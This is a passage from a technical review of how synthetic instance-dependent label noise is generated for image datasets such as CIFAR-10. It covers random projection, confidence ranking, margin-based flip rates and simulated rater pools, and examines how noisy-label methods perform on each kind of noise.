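The appendix also gives the flip rates a mean of τ and a standard deviation of 0.1. Those are the values before truncation. At τ = 10%, zero lies only one standard deviation below the mean, and truncation removes the 16% of the bell curve that falls below it. The remaining values have a higher mean:

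q̄ = τ + 0.1 × φ(10τ) / Φ(10τ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. (The upper limit of 1 has no noticeable effect at the usual rates.) For τ = 10% this gives 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.242 / 0.841, or about 12.9%, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.08. The mean is 20.6% at a nominal 20%, and the difference is negligible from 30% upwards.

On CIFAR-10, a nominal 10% therefore produces about 6,400 wrong labels instead of 5,000. The code in tmllab's *CS-Isolate* (2023), a repository for a later paper that shares two authors with the original, has the same discrepancy because it also centres the truncated distribution on the nominal rate. It counts how often each class turns into each other class, but neither reports nor corrects the actual rate. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) also states that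 the average flip rate equals the nominal one. The discrepancy matters when someone compares this noise with uniform flipping at "10%", since almost 30% more labels are wrong, but it does not affect a comparison in which every method trains on the same noisy labels.

### Almost every image has a single wrong label

The three-pixel cat could get any of the wrong labels, but a real CIFAR image can usually get only one. A score is the sum of 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by a random weight, so its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. tmllab's code uses raw pixel values from 0 to 255. Their root mean square is about 135 for a typical CIFAR-10 image, which gives a standard deviation of 135 × √3,072, or about 7,500.

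Softmax turns a 5-point lead into odds of about 148 to 1. Among nine random scores, the highest usually leads the second by about half a standard deviation, which here means thousands of points. The second-highest class gets more than 1% of the errors in only about one image in a thousand. With pixels on the 0 to 255 scale, the three-pixel cat would score 306 for frog, 102 for dog and −127.5 for ship, and practically all its errors would be "frog". Rescaling the pixels to between 0 and 1 helps only a little, because the standard deviation is still about 30 and the second-highest class gets less than 1% of the errors in about four images out of five.

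This makes the noise harsher than uniform flipping at the same rate. With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the correct label has a 60% probability and each wrong label has 4.4%. Here, one wrong label gets nearly all of the 40%. At a 50% flip rate, the correct label and that wrong label are equally likely, so even a learner that knew the noisy probabilities exactly could not identify the correct label by picking the most likely one. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), the paper that introduced CAL, warns that above 50% the generator cannot guarantee that the correct label stays the most likely. It therefore caps each wrong label's probability at 0.9 times that of the correct label and moves the excess to other classes. With a flip rate of 60%, for example, the correct label keeps 40%, the favoured wrong label gets 36%, and the other eight classes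 share the remaining 24%.

With raw pixel values, the noise is also partly class-dependent. Doubling the brightness of a uniformly grey image doubles all its scores and leaves their order unchanged, so all uniformly grey images in the cat class would have the same most likely wrong label. Photographs are not uniformly grey, but raw pixel values are never negative, so all images share a large component of overall brightness. The errors in each class therefore tend to concentrate on a few other classes.

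Which classes receive the wrong labels depends on how many projection matrices a paper draws. *DISC* (2023) follows the original and draws one for each class, while *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* and *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* draw one for the whole dataset. With a single matrix, cats, trucks and ships tend to be mislabelled as the same class, so a few labels receive errors from all the other classes. Results from the two versions are not strictly comparable, even at the same noise rate.

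### The part-dependent method and its results

The part-dependent method of Xia and colleagues builds each image's transition matrix from the matrices of its parts. To find the parts, it trains a network on the noisy labels and then approximates the network's internal representation of each image as a mixture of 10 to 20 shared parts, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It then fits the part matrices to the transition-matrix rows that it estimates from anchor points.

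The best version, PTD-R-V, uses the matrices to reweight the loss. It multiplies each image's loss by the estimated probability that its label is correct, divided by the estimated probability that the image would get that label under the noise. An unlikely label, such as "frog" on an obvious cat, therefore adds little to the loss. The V stands for a final step in which training also adjusts the matrices.

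The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 and averaged the accuracy over five runs. T-Revision, an earlier method, also adjusts its matrix during training but uses the same matrix for all images.

| Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.49 | 68.21 | 60.48 | 49.84 | 38.86 |
| Co-teaching | 76.99 | 72.99 | 67.22 | 49.25 | 42.77 |
| T-Revision | 74.61 | 69.32 | 64.09 | 50.38 | 42.57 |
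| PTD-R-V | 79.01 | 76.05 | 72.28 | 58.62 | 53.98 |

PTD-R-V is the most accurate method at every noise rate, and its lead over plain training grows from 4.5 points at 10% noise to 15.1 points at 50%. Accuracy is low throughout, partly because the researchers did not use data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). All four methods lose a great deal of accuracy between 30% and 50%, by which point the single wrong label is about as common as the correct one.

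It is less clear that the gain comes from estimating each image's matrix well. At 50% noise, the absolute errors in an estimated row of the matrix, summed over all classes, came to 0.945 for an ordinary class-dependent matrix and between 0.81 and 0.84 for the part-dependent one before adjustment. If each image has a single wrong destination, a row with the right average flip rate and flips spread evenly over all nine wrong classes would have an error of about 0.97. Knowing the right destination would reduce that to about 0.16, a remainder due entirely to the blind variation in q. The part-dependent estimate's error is thus much closer to that of the evenly spread row than to the lowest possible. Reweighting may work for other reasons, such as reducing the influence of labels to which the network assigns low probability.

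### A method and its test from the same paper

The generator does not build its noise from parts, so the method does not model that noise exactly. The test still favours the method in one important respect, because the generator gives clear and blurred images the same expected flip rate. This makes the anchor points representative by construction, whereas with human labels they are a poor guide to the errors on blurred images.

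Testing on more datasets does not remove this advantage. Xia and colleagues used the generator on five datasets at five rates each, but all 25 settings have the same blind flip rate. They also did not include a control matched on the average transition matrix. Their results therefore cannot separate the benefit of modelling the image from the method's other effects.

The only test on real label errors used Clothing1M, whose noise rate is about 38%. PTD-R-V reached 71.67% accuracy there, 0.7 points above T-Revision's 70.97%, whereas its lead on CIFAR-10 with 40% generated noise was 8.2 points. PTD-F-V, which uses Forward correction instead of reweighting, reached 70.26% on Clothing1M, below T-Revision. Xia and colleagues conclude that the noise in Clothing1M is probably instance-dependent. The statistical test by Chen and colleagues is much better evidence for that than a 0.7-point lead. The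 small lead suggests that results on generated noise overstate how much the method gains on real errors.

### Later uses of the generator

Scopus has counted at least 249 citations of the paper by Xia and colleagues, although many of the citing papers may not use the generator. *Instance-Dependent Noisy Label Learning via Graphical Modelling* (Garg, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) is a typical example of those that do. Its method, InstanceGM, combines DivideMix with a model of how images and noisy labels arise. The model learns to reconstruct each image from its estimated clean label and some hidden features, and to predict the noisy label from the reconstruction and the clean label. InstanceGM builds on CausalNL, which has a similar model but uses Co-teaching instead of DivideMix.

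| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 50% | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalNL | 81.79 | 78.63 | 41.47 | 32.13 | 72.24 |
| DivideMix | 94.80 | 93.04 | 77.07 | 58.61 | 74.76 |
| InstanceGM | 96.68 | 95.90 | 79.69 | 77.19 | 74.40 |

DivideMix does not model instance-dependent noise, yet its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than two points when the noise rate rose from 20% to 50%. In the same comparison, PTD-R-V reached only 56.32% at 50% noise. The training set-ups differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the methods, but DivideMix's result fits the way the generator works. Wrong labels fall on easy images as often as on hard ones, so they stand out early in training. Even at 50% noise, the correct label is the most common one in a class if the mislabeled images are spread over several other classes. A network that learns the classes before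 it learns the random directions can therefore still predict the correct labels.

InstanceGM beat DivideMix by 18.6 points on CIFAR-100 with 50% generated noise, but trailed it by 0.4 points on the real noise of Clothing1M. It led again on the web-noise version of Mini-ImageNet built by Jiang and colleagues, by 58.38% to 50.96% at a 20% noise rate and by 39.62% to 34.50% at 80%. Results on generated noise therefore predicted the better method on real web noise but not on Clothing1M, and they overstated the largest gain.

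More recent papers use "instance-dependent" for different procedures, so a column heading alone doesn't identify the noise used. *Drainage* (2025) adopts the part-dependent noise model at 20%, 40% and 50%, but describes it as based on the prediction errors of a deep network. The generator by Xia and colleagues uses no trained network, so either the description is wrong or the labels come from a different procedure. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) divides the dataset into 50 groups and gives each a random transition matrix in which the correct label has the largest probability. If the division ignores the images' content, the noise is class-dependent, because each image's expected label depends only on its class. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) reports instance-dependent results beside uniform and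 class-dependent ones, and cites an earlier paper for the procedure.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* criticises random projection because, when label errors come from hidden transformations of an image's features, it is hard to say why a particular image has a wrong label. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, point out that random directions may not reproduce the errors of human experts. They replace the random weights with a network trained on clean images, so that a wrong label is plausible for its image, according to the network's predictions. Their generator still draws the flip rate from the same truncated normal distribution, so a blurred scan is no more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

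## Generating noise from a network's own confidence

Random projection gives a sharp photograph and a blurred one the same chance of a wrong label. To make that chance depend on how difficult an image is, generators usually measure difficulty by the uncertainty of a classifier trained on the clean labels. Images the classifier is uncertain about get wrong labels, and each new label is the incorrect class it rates most probable.

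Berthon and colleagues built an early generator of this kind in 2020. They trained a classifier on a small part of the data, adjusted its probabilities on a second clean part, and used it to label the rest. Chen and colleagues objected that this leaves some of the dataset without noise and makes the errors depend heavily on the small training part. Their generator needs one round of training and can corrupt a whole dataset at any noise rate.

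### Ranking images by average confusion

The generator starts from n images with clean labels and a target noise rate p.

1. Train a network on the clean labels for T epochs with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
2. After every epoch, record the network's probability for each class on each training image.
3. Average these probabilities over all T epochs.
4. Score each image by the highest average probability of any wrong class, and note which class that is.
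5. Sort the whole dataset by score. Give the top p% of images the wrong class noted in step 4, and leave the other labels alone.

Averaging the probabilities across epochs matters because the network trains on the images it scores. By the last epoch it has fitted nearly all the clean labels, so its final probabilities would show little confusion. Suppose training lasts three epochs and the network's probability of "dog" for a blurred cat is 50%, then 44%, then 26%. The average is 40%, although the network ends up favouring "cat".

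The table works through five invented images.

| Image | Average probabilities | Score | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred cat | cat 48%, dog 40%, frog 12% | 0.40 | dog |
| Dog on a sofa | dog 70%, cat 28%, frog 2% | 0.28 | cat |
| Cat in long grass | cat 62%, frog 25%, dog 13% | 0.25 | frog |
| Frog | frog 90%, cat 7%, dog 3% | 0.07 | cat |
| Sharp cat | cat 95%, dog 3%, frog 2% | 0.03 | dog |

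At a noise rate of 20%, only the blurred cat gets a wrong label. At 40%, the dog also gets the label "cat", and at 60%, the cat in long grass gets the label "frog". Images mislabeled at one rate stay mislabeled at every higher rate.

The network's scores fully determine the noisy labels. Each image's transition matrix contains only zeros and ones, so its label is either always flipped or never flipped. This violates the Massart condition, which requires every flip rate to be below one half. A learner that reproduced the noisy labelling rule on new images would misclassify about p% of them, whereas under uniform flipping the ideal learner loses no accuracy until the noise rate reaches (K − 1) / K. Selecting only the correctly labelled images would also remove the most confusing images from the training set.

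The generator flips the p% of images with the highest scores, however small those scores are, so the flipped images are difficult only relative to the rest. A rate of 80% would relabel the frog in the table, which the network recognised with 90% confidence. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 40% means 20,000 wrong labels. A network trained with 10% of this noise still classifies 91% of test images correctly, so most of those 20,000 images must be ones that a well-trained network recognises. The ranking also covers the whole dataset, so the noise rate can differ between classes. In the table, a rate of 60% mislabels two of the three cats but not the frog.

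Chen and colleagues released their label files for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so later papers can train on the same errors. But repeated runs on one file measure only the variation in training, not the variation between sets of errors.

### How training differs from training on uniform flips

Chen and colleagues compared training on their confidence-ranked label errors with training on uniform flips, at noise rates of 20% and 40%. The confidence-ranked errors were easier to fit, and with them test accuracy peaked lower and fell less afterwards. On MNIST, the fall began very early in training.

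The experiments also tracked the critical sample ratio, the share of images whose predicted class changes after a small change to the pixels. A high ratio means that the network's class boundaries lie close to many images, as they must for it to memorise isolated errors. The ratio was lower with confidence-ranked noise, which means the network could fit these errors with a simpler rule.

Chen and colleagues describe their observations as consistent with the web-noise results of Jiang and colleagues. The small fall after the peak matches those results, but the low peak conflicts with them, because the networks Jiang and colleagues trained from random weights peaked higher under web noise than under uniform flipping.

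In *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks*, Kamabattula, Musini and colleagues (2021) train a network on clean labels and stop at an epoch where it classifies a chosen share of the training images correctly, for example 80%. The network's predictions at that epoch become the labels, so 20% of them are wrong. Their control has the same confusions between classes but picks the mislabelled images at random. Uniform flipping is a weaker control for this comparison because it matches only the noise rate.

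On CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, a ResNet-32 learned few of the control's wrong labels at first and more of them later, while its test accuracy dropped. With the network-generated errors, it learned correct and wrong labels together from the start, and its test accuracy stayed almost flat late in training. The two datasets had the same transition matrix, so the difference came from which images were mislabeled. The pattern held on CIFAR-100 at 50% noise, and on CIFAR-10 when the errors were spread almost evenly over the classes.

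Kamabattula and colleagues take a flat test curve as the mark of realistic noise because they saw one on Animal-10N, a dataset of easily confused animals. This is weak evidence, because only about 8% of the labels in Animal-10N are wrong, and a network might lose little accuracy even if it memorised them all.

### SEAL and the methods it was compared with

SEAL, the method Chen and colleagues propose against this noise, averages a network's predictions over every epoch up to convergence, then retrains the network on those averages. The cycle runs three times on CIFAR-10 and ten times on MNIST.

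The reasoning is that a network's probability for the true class of a mislabelled image often rises and falls several times before the network memorises the wrong label. The average reflects these rises and removes the need to choose when to stop, but it requires training the network several times.

The table shows accuracy at the last epoch, averaged over three runs. GCE is a robust version of cross-entropy, DMI is a robust loss based on information theory, and DAC lets the classifier abstain on doubtful examples in exchange for a penalty.

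| Method | MNIST, 40% | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-10, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 65.83 | 91.25 | 75.68 |
| Forward | 68.30 | 91.06 | 71.12 |
| DAC | 65.69 | 90.94 | 74.80 |
| GCE | 69.78 | 90.97 | 76.71 |
| DMI | 67.65 | 91.26 | 77.81 |
| Co-teaching | 79.30 | 91.22 | 78.72 |
| SEAL | 80.73 | 91.32 | 82.98 |

At 10% noise on CIFAR-10, all seven methods are within 0.4 points of each other, so the comparison is informative only at higher rates. At 40%, SEAL leads plain training by 7.3 points and Co-teaching by 4.3.

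Plain training on MNIST gives almost the accuracy expected under the deterministic rule. Accuracy is 94.07% at 10% noise, 85.62% at 20%, 75.75% at 30% and 65.83% at 40%. From 20% onwards, each further ten points of noise lowers accuracy by nearly ten points, so the network repeats the wrong labels on new digits about as often as it saw them in training.

Forward correction is 4.6 points worse than plain training at 40% noise on CIFAR-10. It estimates its single matrix from the images that the network classifies most confidently, which the generator rarely mislabels. The matrix should therefore underestimate the noise and leave the loss almost unchanged. That fits the results at 10% and 20%, where Forward is within 0.2 points of plain training, but it does not explain the drop at higher rates. Forward is also unstable at 30%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

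Co-teaching does well, although the small-loss rule should fail when wrong labels are easy to fit. The five images suggest why. For a network with the average probabilities in the table, the blurred cat has a loss of 0.92 with the label "dog" and 0.73 with the label "cat", so the wrong label is hard to detect. The dog on the sofa has a loss of 1.27 with the label "cat" and 0.36 with the label "dog", so its wrong label is easier to detect. The rule fails on the most confusing images, but at a noise rate of 40% many of the wrong labels are on images that the network recognises fairly well.

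Lu and He (2022), in *SELC*, tested a later method on the same noise and repeated the published baselines. SELC also averages past predictions, but within a single training run. Each image's target starts as its noisy label, and at every epoch the method moves the target a tenth of the way towards the network's current prediction. Updating begins shortly before the estimated point at which memorisation sets in. Their paper also reports several of the same methods under uniform flipping:

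| Method on CIFAR-10 | Uniform flipping, nominal 40% | Confidence-ranked, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81.88 | 75.68 |
| Forward | 83.25 | 71.12 |
| GCE | 87.13 | 76.71 |
| DAC | 90.71 | 74.80 |
| SELC | 91.18 | 84.23 |

Only comparisons within a column are safe, because the columns use different networks and nominal 40% uniform flipping leaves only about 36% of the labels wrong. DAC is 8.8 points ahead of plain training in one column and 0.9 behind in the other. GCE's advantage shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.0. As before, the best method, here SELC, is the same in both columns, but the order below it changes.

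### Flip rates that fall with the margin

A less abrupt generator gives each image a probability of being wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, define a family called polynomial-margin-diminishing noise, or PMD noise. For two classes, let η(x) be the probability that the clean label of image x is positive. Near the boundary, where η(x) is within a distance t₀ of one half, the flip rates can take any value. Further out they have an upper limit. For a clearly positive image, the chance of a flip to negative can be at most

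c₁ (1 − η(x))^(1 + c₂),

with c₁ and c₂ both positive, and the condition for clearly negative images mirrors this one. Typical members of a class therefore keep nearly clean labels, while ambiguous images may be mislabelled more often than not.

To create the noise on CIFAR images, Zhang and colleagues train a network on the original labels and treat its probabilities as the true ones. They even draw new "clean" labels from these probabilities, which makes the network the best possible classifier by construction. The margin m of an image is the probability of its most likely class minus that of the second most likely. The generator changes the label from the first class to the second with one of three probabilities:

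- Type I: ½ − ½m²
- Type II: 1 − m³
- Type III: 1 − (m³ + m² + m) / 3

| Margin | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 99.9% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 27.1% | 18.7% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

A constant then multiplies all the flip probabilities to bring the overall noise rate to 35% or 70%.

Strictly, the three formulas do not fit the definition. As an image becomes clearer, the value of each formula shrinks in proportion to the probability left for other classes, while the definition requires it to shrink faster. The mismatch may matter little in practice, because a large enough c₁ satisfies the limit on any finite dataset, but the method's formal guarantee does not obviously cover the experiments.

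That method, progressive label correction (PLC), starts with plain training. It then changes a label wherever the network is much more confident in another class, and continues training while gradually lowering the confidence it requires. Zhang and colleagues prove that with unlimited PMD noise, and under assumptions about the model and the data, the final classifier agrees with the best possible one on nearly all images. PMD noise suits PLC because it rarely mislabels clear images, and PLC relies on confident predictions being right.

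The table shows accuracy for Type I noise, averaged over three runs. The last column adds 60% uniform flipping to the Type I noise. SL is another robust loss, and LRT is another label-correction method. For CIFAR-100 at 35%, the paper prints identical PLC results for Types II and III, which may be a copying error.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 35% | CIFAR-10, 70% | CIFAR-100, 35% | CIFAR-100, 70% | CIFAR-10, with uniform |
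|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 78.11 | 41.98 | 57.68 | 39.32 | 64.25 |
| Co-teaching+ | 79.97 | 40.69 | 56.70 | 39.53 | 55.49 |
| GCE | 80.65 | 36.52 | 58.37 | 40.01 | 67.43 |
| SL | 79.76 | 36.29 | 55.20 | 40.02 | 67.63 |
| LRT | 80.98 | 41.52 | 56.74 | 45.29 | 59.22 |
| PLC | 82.80 | 42.74 | 60.01 | 45.92 | 72.21 |

At 35% noise, all five methods beat plain training on CIFAR-10, but three of them do worse than plain training on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weaker methods are too conservative and train on a small, unrepresentative part of the data.

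At 70% noise on CIFAR-10, only PLC beats plain training, by 0.8 points with a standard deviation of about 2. Little improvement was possible because, for flip probabilities to average 70%, at least 40% of the images must have a flip probability above one half. On those images the wrong label is more likely than the correct one, and an algorithm without clean data cannot know that the less common label is correct.

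The last column shows how much the kind of noise matters at a high rate. Between 50% and 70% of the labels in the mixtures are wrong, and the mixtures with 60% uniform flipping are presumably near the top of that range. Plain training reaches 64.25% accuracy on these, compared with 41.98% when all the errors are between an image's two most likely classes. GCE and SL rank second and third on the mixture but last without the uniform errors.

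PLC also beat plain training on datasets with real label errors, by 5.1 points on Clothing1M, 4.0 on Animal-10N and 3.6 on a web-collected set of food photographs. These gains were close to its 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 with 35% Type I noise. SEAL gained 1.6 points on Clothing1M, compared with 7.3 on generated noise.

### Looking for similar images

A network that has fitted its training data packs the images of each class tightly together, which hides, for example, how much a particular cat resembles the dogs. To recover these resemblances, Algan and Ulusoy (2020), in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, use knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. They train a first network and divide its raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities and makes the small differences between wrong classes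 visible. A second network of the same size learns from a mixture of these soft labels and the original ones. Algan and Ulusoy then relabel the images on which the second network is uncertain as the class they resemble.

For comparison, they also tested uniform flipping, class-dependent noise built from a network's confusions, and locally concentrated noise, which mislabels whole clusters of images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, plain training with 35% noise reached 89% test accuracy for uniform and class-dependent noise, 83% for concentrated noise and 76% for similarity-based noise. At 75% noise, class-dependent errors were instead the most harmful, with 21% accuracy against 43% for similarity-based errors.

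Training on all of the images instead of 10% of them raised accuracy under uniform flipping from 82% to 89%. Under similarity-based noise, more data did not help, with accuracy at 77% for 10% of the images and 76% for all of them. A noisy validation set did not reveal the problem, because accuracy on it was 83%, well above the 76% on clean test images.

The ranking of methods on CIFAR-100 at 35% noise also depended on the generator. D2L adjusts the training when it detects signs that the network has started to overfit.

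| Noise | Plain training | Forward, true matrix | Bootstrap | D2L | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 52% | 59% | 57% | 59% | 57% |
| Class-dependent | 52% | 54% | 51% | 54% | 57% |
| Locally concentrated | 31% | 35% | 31% | 26% | 57% |
| Similarity-based | 38% | 41% | 39% | 28% | 55% |

D2L ties for first place under uniform flipping but scores ten points below plain training under similarity-based noise. Co-teaching hardly changes. The table doesn't include the spread across runs, but these differences are too large to be ordinary variation.

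Kamabattula and colleagues criticise what appears to be the same generator because networks learned its wrong labels late in training, as they do with random errors. The generator is therefore not realistic enough by their standard, although that standard is based on Animal-10N.

### Difficult for a network or difficult for a person

These generators assume that images which confuse a network are also the ones that people mislabel. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) tested a related question by measuring how often two observers make mistakes on the same images. Sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet agreed with each other more than people did, and the paper concludes that people and networks very likely use different strategies. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the more accurate networks made errors that were less like human ones. In CIFAR-10N, a classifier's confidence also did little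 to predict which images the workers mislabeled.

The second part of the objection is that comparisons between methods may be unfair. If networks tend to make the same mistakes, noise generated by one network contains errors that the next is already inclined to make. Chen and colleagues used the same architecture and training settings throughout, which may partly explain how easily their networks fitted the noise. SEAL and the noise generator also both average a network's outputs over all epochs.

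It is unclear whether this helps SEAL. The generator mislabels the images for which the network's average output gives the most probability to a wrong class, and SEAL's own average would probably favour the same wrong class on the worst of them. But averaging should recover the true class on the many flipped images that a network recognises well. Testing SEAL on noise from a different kind of network would show which effect is larger.

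Kamabattula and colleagues found that a nine-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-110 learned the generated errors in the same way as the ResNet-32, so the training pattern does not require one particular architecture. But all three are convolutional networks, and *Beyond accuracy* found that such networks make similar errors.

A more direct reply is to compare generated labels with human ones, as Gu and colleagues did. They used a pool of networks as annotators, increased the share of human errors in CIFAR-10H to match the generated noise rate, and measured the distance between the two sets of labels, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. At about 22% noise, the distance was 0.301 for the networks' labels, 0.320 for class-dependent flips with the same confusions and 0.335 for uniform flips. The networks' labels were the closest to human ones, but their distance was only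 about 6% smaller than that of the class-dependent flips.

Chen and colleagues support the realism of their labels with example images rather than a measured distance of this kind. Their generator also gives each image a single fixed label, whereas the three CIFAR-10N workers seldom made the same mistake on the same image. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* criticises both classifier-generated noise and random projection because the cause of a particular wrong label stays hidden.

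## Generating noise with simulated annotators

Gu and colleagues imitate the disagreement between human annotators with a pool of networks, which they call raters, that each stand in for one annotator.

### From a pool of networks to one label per image

The procedure needs only a dataset with clean labels.

1. Divide the training images into two halves, and set aside part of each half for validation.
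2. Train a varied pool of raters on the clean labels of the first half. For CIFAR-10 the pool has ten raters, with designs such as Inception, MobileNet, VGG and ResNet.
3. Use every rater to label every image in the second half with the class it rates most probable.
4. For each of these images, pick one rater at random and keep only its label.

Researchers then train the noisy-label methods on the second half, choose settings on its noisy validation images, and measure accuracy on the original clean test set.

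Suppose five of the ten raters label a blurred photograph of a cat "cat", four label it "dog" and one labels it "frog". The random pick gives the photograph those labels with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, which form its row of T(x). If all ten raters label a sharp photograph of a cat correctly, its label is always right. The chance of an error and the likely wrong label therefore both depend on the image. When eight of ten raters call a cat a dog, the wrong label is more common than the right one, so a network trained on this noise can also learn a false rule.

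The raters never train on the images they label, so their mistakes appear without the averaging over epochs that Chen and colleagues needed. On CIFAR-10, training the raters uses about 25,000 images. The noisy-label methods train only on the rest, so their accuracies are not comparable with published results on all 50,000 images.

The noise rate is the share of wrong answers across the whole pool of raters, so the experimenter adjusts it indirectly, by making the raters better or worse. On CIFAR-10, pools trained for 80,000, 17,000 and 5,000 steps had error rates of 11%, 19% and 48%. Longer training does not guarantee fewer errors when other settings change too. On CIFAR-100, raters trained for 10,000 steps at a low learning rate had an error rate of 25%, while raters trained for 200,000 steps at a higher one had an error rate of 38%. Gu and colleagues list this need for careful tuning as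 a limitation.

### Measuring the distance to human labels

To check whether the raters err like people, Gu and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, the dataset from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). It has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, enough to estimate how often people choose each class for a given picture. Let hⱼ(x) be the share of human labels for image x that name class j, and gⱼ(x) the same share among the generated labels. The mean total variation distance over n images is

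d = (1/n) Σₓ ½ Σⱼ |hⱼ(x) − gⱼ(x)|.

Suppose people label the blurred cat "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 36% and "frog" 4%. The raters' shares of 50%, 40% and 10% differ from these by 10, 4 and 6 points. Half the sum of these differences is 10 points, so the distance is 0.10. Uniform flipping at 22% would assign "cat" 78% of the time and each other class about 2.4%, a distance of 0.35. On a sharp cat that every person and every rater labels correctly, the distance is 0 for the raters and 0.22 for uniform flipping.

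The CIFAR-10H annotators were wrong only 4.8% of the time, compared with about 18% for a single CIFAR-10N worker. Gu and colleagues therefore raised the share of wrong human labels to match the raters' error rates on the test images, which were 13.0%, 21.7% and 52.4%. For comparison, they generated uniform flips at the same rates and class-dependent flips based on the raters' confusions, with ten labels per image in each case.

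| Noise rate | Uniform flipping | Class-dependent | Simulated raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | 0.207 ± 0.005 | 0.196 ± 0.005 | 0.180 ± 0.005 |
| 21.7% | 0.335 ± 0.008 | 0.320 ± 0.008 | 0.301 ± 0.008 |
| 52.4% | 0.787 ± 0.019 | 0.766 ± 0.019 | 0.742 ± 0.019 |

The raters come closest at every rate, but their distance is only 13%, 10% and 6% smaller than that of uniform flipping. Class-dependent flips achieve a little under half of this improvement, so the rest comes from making the noise depend on the individual image. At the highest rate, the 95% confidence intervals for the raters and class-dependent flips overlap.

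The three generators' results look less impressive beside a dataset with no noise, which would be closer to the human labels than any of them at the lowest noise rate. For one image, the distance between the clean label and the human labels is the share of human labels that are wrong, so clean labels would be about 0.13 or less from the human ones. Noisy labels can be farther away because a misplaced error counts twice, once on the image that has it and once on the image that should have had it. Two datasets with 13% errors can therefore be at most about 0.26 apart. The raters' distance of 0.180 is about 70% of that maximum, compared with 80% for uniform flipping. Some of the distance is unavoidable, since ten labels give only a rough estimate of an image's probabilities.

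The target matches real human labelling less closely as the error rate rises. Raising the rate from 4.8% to 13.0% means counting each wrong label about three times, and raising it to 52.4% means counting each one about 22 times. At 52.4%, a photograph that 47 people labelled "cat" and three labelled "dog" would have 47 "cat" labels and 66 "dog" labels. The lowest rate is therefore the most informative row of the table. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* later reported that labels generated from degraded CIFAR-10 images can be closer to the human labels than those of an existing synthetic benchmark.

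### Five methods on paired noise

Gu and colleagues then tested whether the type of noise changes how methods perform. For each of four tasks, they made datasets with rater noise at three rates and paired each with a uniformly flipped version at the same rate. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two with only two classes, Cats vs Dogs and PatchCamelyon (microscope scans of lymph-node tissue). All the methods trained a ResNet-50. MCSoftMax, the only method new here, adds random variation to the network's scores, by an amount that depends on the image, and averages the resulting probabilities. The table gives test accuracy at the middle noise rate, with rater noise first and uniform flipping second.

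| Method | CIFAR-10, 19% | CIFAR-100, 38% | PatchCamelyon, 18% | Cats vs Dogs, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 78.4 / 72.9 | 51.1 / 34.4 | 78.9 / 82.2 | 85.4 / 88.8 |
| Bootstrap | 77.6 / 74.8 | 51.5 / 35.9 | 78.6 / 81.4 | 87.3 / 89.0 |
| Co-teaching | 81.6 / 86.2 | 52.7 / 44.6 | 80.1 / 81.4 | 89.7 / 92.6 |
| MCSoftMax | 79.8 / 75.5 | 53.0 / 41.2 | 79.4 / 83.7 | 87.6 / 90.4 |
| MentorMix | 83.4 / 86.9 | 56.4 / 53.9 | 76.2 / 83.0 | 90.0 / 92.0 |

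On CIFAR-100, every method was more accurate with rater noise at all three noise rates. On the two-class tasks, accuracy was lower with rater noise in 28 of 30 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, Co-teaching and MentorMix, which both rely on the small-loss rule, always did worse with rater noise, while the other three methods usually did better until the noise rate reached 48%.

The algorithms gained less over plain training with rater noise than under uniform flipping in 22 of the 24 comparisons on the two CIFAR datasets. Averaged over the three noise rates on CIFAR-100, Co-teaching gained 10.8 points under uniform flipping and 1.8 with rater noise, and MentorMix gained 18.6 and 4.0. Plain training lost less accuracy with rater noise, which left less to recover, but this doesn't fully explain the smaller gains. At 48% noise on CIFAR-10, plain training was about equally accurate with both kinds of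 noise (60.1% and 61.9%), yet MentorMix gained 9.3 points with rater noise and 17.0 under uniform flipping.

MentorMix was the best method on CIFAR-100 in all six settings. The order of the other methods there, and the rankings on the two-class tasks, were less stable. On PatchCamelyon, MCSoftMax came first under uniform flipping at every rate. With rater noise at 23%, it came last at 72.3%, 3.4 points below plain training, although its standard deviation was 6.7 points. On Cats vs Dogs, Co-teaching beat MentorMix by 2.0 and 0.6 points at the two lower uniform rates but trailed it by 0.6 and 0.3 points with rater noise. Differences this small could change in another set of runs. Gu and colleagues left Forward correction out of the tables because it did not clearly improve on plain training with rater noise. On ImageNet, none of the methods did significantly better than plain training.

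### Why the number of classes matters

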